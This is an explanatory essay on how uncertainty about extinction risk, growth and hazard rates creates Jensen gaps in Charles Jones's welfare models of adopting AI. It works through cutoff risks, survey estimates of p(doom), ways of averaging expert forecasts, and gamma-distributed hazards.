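# Jensen gaps in AI catastrophe models: expected welfare versus welfare at expected parameters

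## The growth-versus-extinction model and two ways to compute its welfare

Economic models of advanced AI weigh faster growth and longer lives against a risk of human extinction. Each computes social welfare from a few inputs, such as the size of the risk, the growth rate and the death rate. Nobody knows these inputs well, and economists can handle the uncertainty in two ways. They can set every uncertain input to its mean and compute welfare once, which gives plug-in welfare. Or they can compute welfare for each possible set of inputs and average the results, weighted by probability, which gives expected welfare. The two figures generally differ. Expected welfare minus plug-in welfare is a Jensen gap, and its sign depends on the input and the welfare formula.

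The choice is between racing (adopting advanced AI, or continuing to run it, at full speed) and pausing (not adopting it, or delaying it while safety improves). Standard decision theory ranks the two by expected welfare. Plug-in welfare is a shortcut that is harmless in some formulas and misleading in others.

### Jensen's inequality

On a 120-kilometre drive, a car averages 40 km/h in heavy traffic and 60 km/h in light traffic, and the two conditions are equally likely. The trip takes either three hours or two, so the average time is 2.5 hours. At the average speed of 50 km/h, it would take 2.4 hours, so a driver who uses that speed underestimates the average time by six minutes. The error arises because travel time is a curved function of speed, not because the driver is too optimistic or pessimistic about traffic. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h adds 36 minutes, while speeding up from 50 to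 60 cuts only 24.

A curve that bends this way is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points never runs below it. For a convex curve, the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output at the average input. This is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. For a concave curve, which bends the other way, the inequality reverses, and for a straight line the two quantities are equal. *Performance in a variable world* (Denny, 2019) gives a concave case from biology. A hypothetical animal spends half the day at a body temperature of 21°C and half at 31°C. Its average metabolic rate is lower than its rate at a steady 26°C, the average of the two temperatures, because the curve relating metabolism to temperature is concave in that range. Managers who plan budgets and schedules often assume that the output at the average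 input is the average output, a mistake that *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (Savage, 2026) calls the "flaw of averages".

In symbols, let f be the curve and X the uncertain input, with mean μ and variance σ². The Jensen gap is

E[f(X)] − f(μ).

With welfare in place of f, the first term is expected welfare and the second is plug-in welfare. A Taylor expansion around the mean gives a quick estimate of the gap. Near μ, f(X) is roughly f(μ) + f′(μ)(X − μ) + ½f″(μ)(X − μ)². On taking the average, the middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean average to zero, and what remains is

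Jensen gap ≈ ½ · f″(μ) · σ².

So the sign of the gap depends on which way the curve bends, and its size depends on how sharply the curve bends and how uncertain the input is. A mean-preserving spread, which makes an input more uncertain without changing its mean, enlarges the estimated gap in proportion to the variance.

For the drive, f(s) = 120/s, the second derivative at 50 km/h is 0.00192, and the variance of the speed is 100. Half the product of the last two is 0.096 hours, which is close enough to the true gap of 0.1 hours for most purposes. The approximation gets worse as uncertainty grows. If the speeds are 20 and 80 km/h, the mean is still 50, but the true gap is 1.35 hours and the approximation gives 0.86. Denny likewise warns that, for temperature, the formula is reasonably accurate when the range of inputs is small but can be badly wrong when it is large.

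Two papers in pure mathematics show how far off the half-variance approximation can be. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) replaces it with a guaranteed range for the gap, based on the variance and the shape of the curve over all the values the input can take. For speeds between 40 and 60 km/h, that range is 0.08 to 0.12 hours. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) gives an upper bound on the approximation's error, which grows with the curve's third derivative and with the average cubed distance from the mean. It also adds terms for skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, because variance doesn't distinguish a long upper tail from a long lower one. Both refinements matter for AI, where someone's beliefs about growth or risk may well span a factor of ten and have one long tail. In such cases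 the half-variance formula is useful for finding the sign of a gap and its rough size. To calculate the gap itself, it is safer to follow Denny's recommendation to run many possible values through the curve and average the results.

Health economists have already had to deal with this problem. Their models track patients between states such as healthy, ill and dead, using inputs estimated from limited evidence. Thom (2022), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model*, cites the British evaluation of rivaroxaban, a drug for artery disease. The drug cost £16,602 per extra quality-adjusted year of life with every input at its mean, but £8,138 when the model was run over the whole distribution of inputs. Thom then compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated choices between two treatments, and they gave different answers about which treatment was cost-effective in 2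 to 7% of cases. Using mean inputs therefore usually picks the right treatment, and presumably fails when the choice is close. The twofold difference for rivaroxaban is probably larger than is typical, partly because the figure is a ratio, and Thom found ratios less stable than differences. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, now tells its committees to take their preferred estimates from the model averaged over the input distribution where possible, unless the model is linear.

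### Running AI for T years

The later calculations start from two models built by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. He set them out in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In the first model, society chooses how many years T to run a powerful AI. Running it raises consumption per person from c₀ to c₀·exp(gT), where g is the growth rate. The world survives with probability exp(−δT), where δ is a hazard rate: the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Afterwards the survivors, if there are any, consume the same amount forever. With N people, a discount rate ρ on future welfare, and a utility function u(c) that converts consumption into wellbeing, expected utility is

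exp(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀·exp(gT)).

To find the best T, compare the cost and benefit of running the AI slightly longer. The cost is a chance δ of losing everything, worth δ·u(c) per person. The benefit is extra consumption of g·c, which is worth u′(c) per unit. N and ρ multiply both sides and cancel. Running on is worthwhile as long as δ·v(c) is below g, where

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

expresses what one more year alive is worth to a person, counted in years of consumption. Where there is an interior optimum, it is the point at which v(c) equals g/δ. With the utility functions Jones uses, v(c) rises as people get richer, so a growing society has steadily more to lose from extinction relative to what another year of growth adds. For g Jones takes 10% a year, which he regards as giving AI the benefit of the doubt, since American growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. For the hazard he tries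 1% and 2% a year, figures he describes as "completely made up", and the best T changes drastically between them.

### What a year of life is worth

Everything now depends on the utility function. Jones uses the standard one in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1.

The curvature parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1 (log utility), a quarter if γ = 2 and an eighth if γ = 3.

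Economists usually leave out the constant ū because it doesn't affect a choice between two consumption paths if everyone is alive on both. It does matter when one path can end in extinction. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero, which is only a choice of scale, but being alive must then have positive utility to be better than being dead. With γ = 2 and no constant, utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so human extinction would count as an improvement. Adding a large enough ū fixes this. When γ is above 1, ū is also an upper bound on utility, however much people consume.

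Jones estimates ū from the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from how much people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. He uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. In his calibration, US consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Setting today's consumption to c₀ = 1 gives v(1) = 6. For γ = 2, the formula for v reduces to ū·c − 1, so ū = 7.

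Hall and Jones (2007) had earlier used this way of valuing life to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. As people get richer, the value of additional consumption falls quickly, while extra years of life do not have the same diminishing returns. With ū = 7 and γ = 2, however, utility reaches zero at one seventh of current American consumption, or about 5,700 dollars a year, and below that the formula implies that life is worse than death. Few people would accept this as a description of the world's poor. It doesn't affect the baseline calculation, in which consumption starts at the American average and only rises, but it is a reason not to apply the function to scenarios where AI makes people much poorer.

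### A single gamble on faster growth

In the second model, society either adopts AI for good or never does, so there is no T to choose. At the moment of adoption, society faces a one-time probability that everyone dies. Jones again writes this as δ, although in the first model δ was a rate per year. If humanity survives, consumption grows at a faster rate g from then on, and the yearly death rate m may fall as well.

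Welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date. Population grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m, so the weight on utility t years ahead shrinks at the rate ρ − b + m. Call this rate R: time preference net of births, plus mortality. Jones sets ρ − b to 1% and m to 1%, the latter corresponding to a life expectancy of 100 years, so R is 2%. With γ = 2 and both starting consumption and starting population set to 1, utility at time t is 7 − exp(−gt). Discounting each part at the rate R and adding up over all future time gives

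U = 7/R − 1/(R + g).

The first term, 7/0.02 = 350, is what welfare would be if consumption were infinite from the first day. The second term is the shortfall from that ceiling because consumption is finite. Without AI, growth is 2% and the shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25, so welfare is 325. With AI, growth is 10% and the shortfall is 1/0.12 = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7. One unit is worth about one year of current consumption for one person. These totals are calculated from Jones's formula, since his paper reports only the cutoffs that follow from them.

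Adoption raises expected welfare if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The highest one-time risk that passes this test is the cutoff risk:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

That is the figure Jones reports. Moving permanently from 2% to 10% growth justifies accepting at most about a one-in-twenty chance of extinction. An immediate "singularity" with infinite consumption would remove the whole shortfall and raise welfare to 350, but it would justify a risk of at most 7.1%.

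The result depends heavily on γ. The cutoffs in the table below are Jones's. The other columns come from putting his parameter values into his equation, with ū reset each time so that a year of life stays worth six years of consumption.

| Curvature γ | ū | Welfare without AI (2% growth) | Welfare with AI (10% growth) | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 35% |
| 2 | 7 | 325 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
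| 3 | 6.5 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 1.9% |

The first row approximates log utility, because the general formula divides by 1 − γ and is undefined at γ = 1. Solving the log case separately gives a cutoff of 36%. Near log utility, faster growth raises welfare by more than half, so a one-in-three chance of extinction seems acceptable. At γ = 3, the same growth raises welfare by about 2%.

The value of life matters too, though less. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, while *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses about $10 million. With the higher figure in Jones's calibration and consumption kept at $40,000, a year of life is worth almost nine years of consumption, and the γ = 2 cutoff falls from 4.9% to 3.4%. This probably overstates the change, since consumption has also risen.

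Jones does not offer 4.9% as policy advice, and he names several things the models leave out. Spending on safety might lower the risk, in which case it might be best to wait until it has. The second model only allows a permanent pause, so it would have to be extended to study delay. His planner also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people would consider the second much worse and would therefore want a lower cutoff.

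### Where the uncertain inputs enter

Jones's term "expected utility" can mislead here, because his formulas average over whether extinction happens, given the risk δ, but not over the possible values of δ, g and m. His tables vary these inputs across cells, but each cell uses a single value for each input. Every cutoff above therefore comes from comparing plug-in welfares. An economist who is unsure whether AI would bring 3% growth or 17% has to run the formula at both and average the results.

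At γ = 2, the margin for error is fairly thin because AI adds 16.7 units to a total of 325. If expected welfare with AI were 5 units (about 1.5%) below or above the plug-in figure of 341.7, the cutoff risk would be 3.5% or 6.3%, respectively. The same 5 units would matter very little near log utility, where AI adds almost 190.

For γ = 2 in the second model, the full expression for adopting AI is

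(1 − δ) · [7/R − 1/(R + g)], with R = 0.01 + m.

The one-time risk δ appears once, in the factor outside the brackets. Growth g appears once, in the denominator of the shortfall term, and doesn't affect the 7/R before that term. Mortality m is part of R, so it appears in both denominators. Jones also has a variant in which AI halves m. In the first model, the hazard rate is in an exponent, multiplied by the number of years the AI runs. Growth is in another exponent, inside the utility function, which for γ = 2 becomes 7 − exp(−gT).

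Averaging over one input at a time also assumes that the inputs are independent, which Jones doubts. He expects the danger to be greatest in the worlds where AI could raise living standards most. If he is right, a full calculation has to draw δ and g from their joint distribution, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated.

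## One-time extinction risk: only the mean counts, and the upper tail sets the mean

In the model of a single gamble by Jones, the extinction risk δ appears only in the factor (1 − δ), which multiplies welfare with AI. A graph of expected welfare against δ is therefore a straight line, so there is no Jensen gap. If W stands for welfare with AI when humanity survives,

E[(1 − δ) · W] = (1 − E[δ]) · W.

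If the risk is 5% for certain, adopting AI at γ = 2 gives an expected welfare of 0.95 × 341.7 = 324.6, slightly less than the 325 without AI. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 1% or 9%, expected welfare is 338.3 in the first case and 310.9 in the second, and the average is again 324.6. A mean-preserving spread of any width doesn't change expected welfare, provided that the size of the risk is unrelated to the size of the benefits.

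### Chances of chances

Someone who is sure that the risk is 5% and someone who thinks 1% and 9% are equally likely face the same gamble if they can take it only once and can't learn anything first. The two positions differ for many other purposes.

A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with urns. In one set-up, half the urns hold 1% dangerous balls and the other half hold 19%. In another, a tenth of the urns hold 99.1% dangerous balls and the rest hold 0.1%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws one ball has a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous one in either set-up, because 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% and 0.1 × 99.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% both equal 10%.

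Beliefs about δ work the same way. The average of the possible values of δ, weighted by their probabilities, is a single probability of extinction, E[δ]. The spread of those values doesn't enter the formula separately. It would matter if society drew from the same urn every year, as with a yearly hazard.

Some writers doubt that anyone can attach sensible probabilities to the possible values of δ. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that little empirical evidence supports such estimates and recommends that policymakers use other tools alongside probabilities. They may well be right that a government shouldn't base its policy on one number. But Jones's test compares δ with a cutoff, so anyone who applies it has already accepted using a single probability, which has to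 be the mean.

### Medians, best guesses and the upper tail

Errors arise when a modeller uses something other than the mean, such as a median, a "best guess" or a geometric mean. Using the median is harmless if beliefs are symmetric. Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, for instance, spreads the risk evenly between 0% and 2%, so 1% is both the mean and the median. But a person whose best guess is 2% may well think that 10% or 20% is possible. Because the risk can't be below 0%, no lower values can balance these, and the long upper tail pulls the mean above the median.

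A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, is a convenient description of such beliefs. Let M be the median and σ the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The mean is then

E[δ] = M · exp(σ²/2).

The factor exp(σ²/2) comes from a Jensen gap on the log scale. A modeller who averages the logarithms of the possible risks and then exponentiates the result gets the geometric mean, which for a lognormal is also the median. Because the exponential function is convex, this is lower than the mean. The most likely value, M · exp(−σ²), is lower still. With a median of 2% and σ = 1.5, the mean is 6.2% and the most likely value is 0.2%.

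The table shows how quickly the mean moves away from a median of 2%. All its figures are calculated from the lognormal formulas.

| σ | Mean divided by median | Range with 80% probability | Mean | Mean if values above 100% count as 100% | Share of the uncapped mean from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.6% to 7% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 0.3% to 14% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 59% |
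| 2 | 7.39 | 0.15% to 26% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 76% |

The share in the last column is Φ(σ − 1.28), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The top tenth of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above its centre. Each value's contribution to the mean is its probability weighted by its size. For a lognormal, this weighting moves the bell curve of the logarithms up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The threshold is then 1.28 − σ standard deviations above the new centre, so the share beyond it is Φ(σ − 1.28).

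At σ = 1.5, the most dangerous tenth of the possibilities accounts for well over half of the mean. An analyst who counts those possibilities as zero because they seem too speculative gets a mean of 2.5% instead of 6.2%. Estimating the other nine tenths more carefully would not correct this error. In Jones's even spread from 0% to 2%, the top tenth accounts for only 19% of the mean.

At γ = 2, the cutoff risk is 4.9%, so two planners with the same beliefs can reach opposite decisions if one uses the median risk and the other uses the mean. With the median of 2%, adoption gives 334.8, above 325, so the planner races. With the mean of 6.2%, adoption gives 320.6, so the planner pauses.

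The reversal is less secure than it looks, because a lognormal allows probabilities above 100%. With a median of 2% and σ = 1.5, about one value in 220 exceeds 100%. Counting those values as 100% lowers the mean to 5.8%, and discarding them lowers it to 5.4%. Both are still above the cutoff. Another option is to assume that the log odds, ln(δ/(1 − δ)), are normally distributed, which keeps every value below 100%. With the same median and σ, the mean is then 4.8%, just low enough to favor adoption. So at σ = 1.5, a 2% median gives a mean close to the cutoff, and the exact shape of the tail determines whether the mean exceeds it. At σ = 1, the mean stays below the cutoff in all these versions. The choice of version also makes no difference near log utility, where the cutoff is about 36%, or at γ = 3, where even the median of 2% is slightly above the cutoff.

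More uncertainty therefore means more risk if the median is held fixed, but not if the mean is.

Using medians instead of means can cause a larger error when an estimate has several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Multiplying the medians, which are 1% each, gives 0.01%, while multiplying the means, which are 3.7% each, gives 0.14%, nearly fourteen times as high.

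Even the product of the means is too low if high values tend to occur together. Suppose two steps each have a chance of either 10% or 90%, with a mean of 50%. If their values are independent, the probability that both steps happen is 25%. If they always share the same value, the probability is the average of 1% and 81%, which is 41%. Grossi makes a related argument about models in which several layers of protection must all fail. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one value over another, the way the layers are related makes catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

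### What the surveys found

The best-known expert estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In answer to one of several differently worded questions about extinction, 1,321 researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

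At γ = 2, the median is almost exactly at the cutoff in Jones's test, and the mean is more than three times as high. A lognormal with σ of about 1.5 has the same ratio of mean to median, but it can only roughly match the answers because some researchers answered 0%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. At least one researcher in twenty therefore answered 70% or more, and those answers account for at least 3.5 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points.

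Neither figure can serve directly as δ, because the question includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, while Jones's δ covers only the death of everyone. The answers also date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers ran it again in 2024, but Kauk's comparison in November 2026 still uses the older answers.

More recent figures vary widely with the group. The updated version of Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 points. It also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25% in interviews. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of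 50.5% among people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, so the mean and median roughly agree for this group. The paper attributes much of the difference from the researchers to the audience having chosen to attend.

Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their mean answer was 10.2% and their median 10.0%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. With so little spread and no long tail, the choice between mean and median hardly matters. This agreement doesn't make 10% a better estimate than the researchers' scattered answers. Kauk considers it unlikely that the models formed independent judgments, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

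The means in these surveys range from about 3% to 50.5%, a wider gap than the one between the researchers' median and mean. The choice of respondents therefore probably affects the estimate even more than using the mean instead of the median does.

### Froolow's low-risk worlds

Froolow drew a much more optimistic conclusion from uncertainty. The essay starts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe, in which catastrophe occurs only if all six steps happen. Froolow asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and similar sites for the probability of each step, and 42 people answered. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together and repeated this 5,000 times.

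A single low answer makes the whole product low, because no other answer can multiply it by more than 100%. As a result, about a third of the products were below 1%, and only 7.6% were above 35%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and summarized the results with a geometric mean of odds, which gave 1.6%. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of all n odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

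In a smaller example from Froolow's exchange with a critic, catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. This gives four equally likely worlds, with risks of 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. As Froolow stresses, the risk is below 1% in three of the four worlds, and the geometric mean of the odds is also about 1%. But the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 3.24%, and the most dangerous world accounts for 84% of it.

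The critic checked the headline figure of 1.6% with simple arithmetic. If there is a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeds 35%, that possibility alone contributes at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. Another commenter pointed out that finding the arithmetic mean didn't require the simulation. The simulation draws each step independently, so the mean of the products approaches the product of the mean answers. Froolow multiplied the mean answers and got 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation, and attributed the small difference to missing answers.

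The same survey thus produced very different totals, depending on the method:

| Method of combining the answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 simulated products | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds across each respondent's own product | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean across the 5,000 simulated products | 9.65% |
| Product of the arithmetic mean answers to each step | 9.74% |
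| Product of the geometric means of odds for each step | 18.7% |

The last row shows that typical values aren't always too low. Its value is probably so high because many people gave answers well above 50% to some of the steps. For such answers, the long tail runs downwards, and the geometric mean of odds is higher than the arithmetic mean.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on which answers are included and how the model is built. When a commenter asked about outliers, Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the answers and the figure rose to about 7%. Other critics objected that a chain of six necessary steps produces a low number almost automatically. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%. A model with several separate routes to disaster might well give a much higher figure.

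Froolow's main defence was that no single number adequately describes the results. Suppose the average risk of fire in a neighbourhood is 10% a year, but houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk and the others have 1%. Owners should find out who wired their house rather than act on the average, because the owner of a 1% house can skip the expensive insurance, while the owner of a 50% house should sell or rewire.

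This is a good argument for research into how dangerous AI is, but it has no bearing on the value of adopting AI before that research is done. In Jones's choice, society adopts or refuses AI without learning more, so the critics are right about that case, and the figure to use from Froolow's survey is 9.7%. At γ = 2, racing would be better if the risk were 1.6%, but pausing would be better at 9.7%.

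### One person's uncertainty and disagreement among people

Another objection to Froolow is that the spread of survey answers doesn't represent the range of possible worlds. One commenter imagines two respondents. The first is certain that survival depends on something like a fair coin flip. The second thinks it equally likely that making AI safe is very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both put the risk at 50%. If everyone surveyed gave that answer, the results would show no spread, even if every respondent were deeply unsure which kind of world this is.

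Experts can also disagree widely when each is confident. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The average of their figures is about 50%, which neither of them believes.

For one person's uncertainty, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. For combining several people's opinions, the choice of average is open to dispute. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and has asked two experts, one of whom says 1% and the other 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%. Jones's cutoff of 4.9% lies between these two averages.

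If the listener thinks that one expert is right and the other wrong, but can't tell which, each expert stands for a possible world, as the urns did, and the answer is 5.5%. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the experts are equally well informed and each has only some of the evidence. Neither is then simply right or wrong, and the listener is trying to work out what they would conclude if they shared their evidence. One reply to Froolow calls the geometric mean of odds a good default for pooling forecasts by such peers, with several exceptions.

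Suppose both experts see new evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each doubles their odds, and the geometric mean of the odds doubles too. The listener therefore gets the same result by pooling before or after the update, which is another attraction of the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Averaging after the experts update gives 10.1%, while updating their 5.5% average gives 10.4%. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the evidence should also change how much the listener trusts each expert. The expert who said 10% gave the evidence a higher probability, so that expert should get more weight, and both orders then give 10.4%.

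The weakness of the geometric mean of odds is its sensitivity to extreme answers. If one expert says 10% and the other says one in a million, the result is 0.03%, so one confident optimist can bring it close to zero. An answer of 0% makes the result 0% whatever the other experts say, and an answer of 100% makes it 100%. The 2023 survey contains both, so its geometric mean is undefined until someone edits the data. Many of the AI experts in Field's survey had little familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety, so they were not all peers with the same information, which is another reason for caution.

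However beliefs are pooled, a person acting on a range of them should use the arithmetic mean. A commenter gives the example of a button that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean chance is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would wrongly make the button look like a bad bet.

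The same commenter therefore recommends using both averages in turn. The analyst pools the experts' estimates of each input with the geometric mean, puts a distribution around the result to reflect the remaining uncertainty, and acts on the arithmetic mean of that distribution. In the example with two experts, taking the pooled 3.2% as the median of a lognormal with σ = 1 gives a mean of 5.3%, which is above the cutoff again.

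That last increase is justified if the experts gave medians or most likely values, because the analyst then has to add the effect of the upper tail. But if they had already averaged over their own doubts, as someone quoting fair betting odds should, the increase would count the same uncertainty twice. Grace and colleagues asked researchers only what probability they put on the outcome. A careful respondent would have given a mean, but a hurried one may have given a best guess.

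## Hazard that accrues over time: uncertainty raises expected survival

Welfare is linear in a one-time risk, but in Jones's first model the probability of surviving T years of AI is exp(−δT), where δ is the annual hazard rate. Over 40 years, raising δ from 0 to 1% lowers survival from 100% to 67%, a loss of 33 percentage points. Raising it from 1% to 2% lowers survival by another 22 points. Each increase lowers survival by less than the one before, so survival is convex in δ, and by Jensen's inequality expected survival is higher than survival at the mean hazard.

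Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2% a year. Expected survival over 40 years is the average of 1 and 0.449, or 0.72, against 0.67 at the mean hazard of 1%. Over 100 years, it is 0.57 against 0.37. The second derivative of exp(−δT) is T² · exp(−δT), so the half-variance approximation puts the gap at

½ · T² · exp(−μT) · s²,

where μ is the mean hazard and s its standard deviation. Both are 1% in this example. The approximation gives 0.054 for 40 years, which is almost exact, and 0.18 for 100 years, when the true gap is 0.20. A narrower spread matters much less. Jones remarks that the range of uncertainty surely includes hazards of both 1% and 2%. If the two are equally likely, expected survival over 40 years is 0.560, against 0.549 at their mean.

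The gap between expected survival and survival at the mean hazard widens over these horizons, so using expected survival raises the estimated value of a long run of AI more than that of a short one. With log utility, a year of life is worth 6 units today and 16 after 100 years of 10% growth. Multiplying 16 by survival at the mean hazard gives 5.9, so running AI for a century looks slightly worse than never running it, which gives 6. Multiplying 16 by expected survival gives 9.1, so running AI for a century looks much better than never running it.

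At γ = 2, the gap doesn't change whether a run is worthwhile. Utility can't rise above 7, so a run is worthwhile only if humanity has at least a six-in-seven chance of surviving it. The 40-year and 100-year runs fail that test with or without the gap, and the runs that pass are too short for much of a gap to build up. Jones's calculation gives 4.5 years as the best length for a hazard of exactly 1%, and over that time the uncertainty raises survival from 95.6% to 95.7%.

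### Dangerous worlds drop out first

If half of 1,000 possible worlds have no hazard and half have a hazard of 2% a year, then after 40 years all 500 safe worlds remain but only about 225 of the dangerous ones. The dangerous share has fallen from 50% to 31%, so the average hazard among the surviving worlds has fallen from 1% a year to 0.62%. After 100 years it is 0.24%. This average is the effective hazard, the rate at which expected survival is falling at a given date.

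In this example, someone who has lived through 40 years without a catastrophe now has reason to think that their world is probably one of the safe ones. AI has not become any safer, because the hazard in each world is constant.

The same effect appears in death rates. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, gave each person an unobserved "frailty" that multiplies the normal risk of death. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are hardier on average, and the population's death rate rises more slowly than any individual's. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, apply the idea to released convicts, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could happen even if no individual convict improves, provided there are two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each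 with a constant hazard. In their numerical illustration, 80% of a population has a constant hazard of 6% and the rest has a constant hazard of 1%. The observed rate starts at 5% and drifts down towards 1%.

In general, the effective hazard changes at the average rate of change of the individual hazards, minus their variance (Vaupel and Missov, 2014, *Unobserved population heterogeneity*). In the example with 0 and 2%, the variance is 0.0001, so the effective hazard initially falls by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the hazard from AI rose in every world by half that amount each year, the effective hazard would still fall at first.

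Economists know this effect from discounting. The present value of a dollar t years ahead is exp(−rt), which has the same form as survival, with the interest rate r in place of the hazard. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2001) surveyed 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. Even if each of them believes in a constant rate, their wide disagreement makes society's effective rate decline over time. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) explains that the effective rate starts at the average of the possible rates and approaches the lowest, because high rates "effectively discount themselves exponentially out of existence".

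### The formula for a gamma distribution

Weitzman and the demographers both use the gamma distribution, which takes only positive values, has a long upper tail and leads to a simple formula. Its density is proportional to δ^(k−1) · exp(−λδ), with mean k/λ and variance k/λ². Multiplying it by the chance of surviving T years, exp(−δT), turns exp(−λδ) into exp(−(λ + T)δ) and leaves the rest alone. The surviving worlds therefore also follow a gamma distribution, with λ + T in place of λ. Integrating over all values of δ gives

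expected survival = (λ / (λ + T))^k

effective hazard at T = k / (λ + T).

Each year without a catastrophe adds one to λ. A mean of μ and a standard deviation of s correspond to k = μ²/s² and λ = μ/s². If μ and s are both 1% a year, then k = 1 and λ = 100, and expected survival is 100/(100 + T).

The table compares this distribution with a hazard of exactly 1% and with the two-point case. All three have a mean of 1%, and the two uncertain ones have the same standard deviation.

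| Years | Survival, 1% for certain | Expected survival, 0 or 2% | Expected survival, gamma | Effective hazard, 0 or 2% | Effective hazard, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.90% | 0.91% |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62% | 0.71% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.24% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.09 | almost 0 | 0.09% |

For the first few decades, expected survival depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of the hazard rate. Over a thousand years, it depends on how much probability the distribution puts on rates close to zero. The two-point case gives a 50% chance that AI poses no danger, so expected survival never drops below one half. Under the gamma distribution, expected survival eventually approaches zero, but far more slowly than at a constant 1% hazard.

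Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, notes that Britain, France and Norway use gamma discounting for long-term policy, but argues that no social preference in the standard discounted-utility framework supports it in general. His objection concerns interest rates, where the value of a future dollar depends on how rich people are by then. It doesn't apply to survival, because the average of exp(−δT) over the possible hazards is the probability of surviving T years.

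### Very high hazards and long horizons

The upper tail of someone's beliefs can dominate a one-time risk, but for a hazard rate it matters less the longer AI runs. A world with a hazard of 20% a year has almost no chance of lasting 40 years, so raising the hazard to 200% a year can hardly make things worse.

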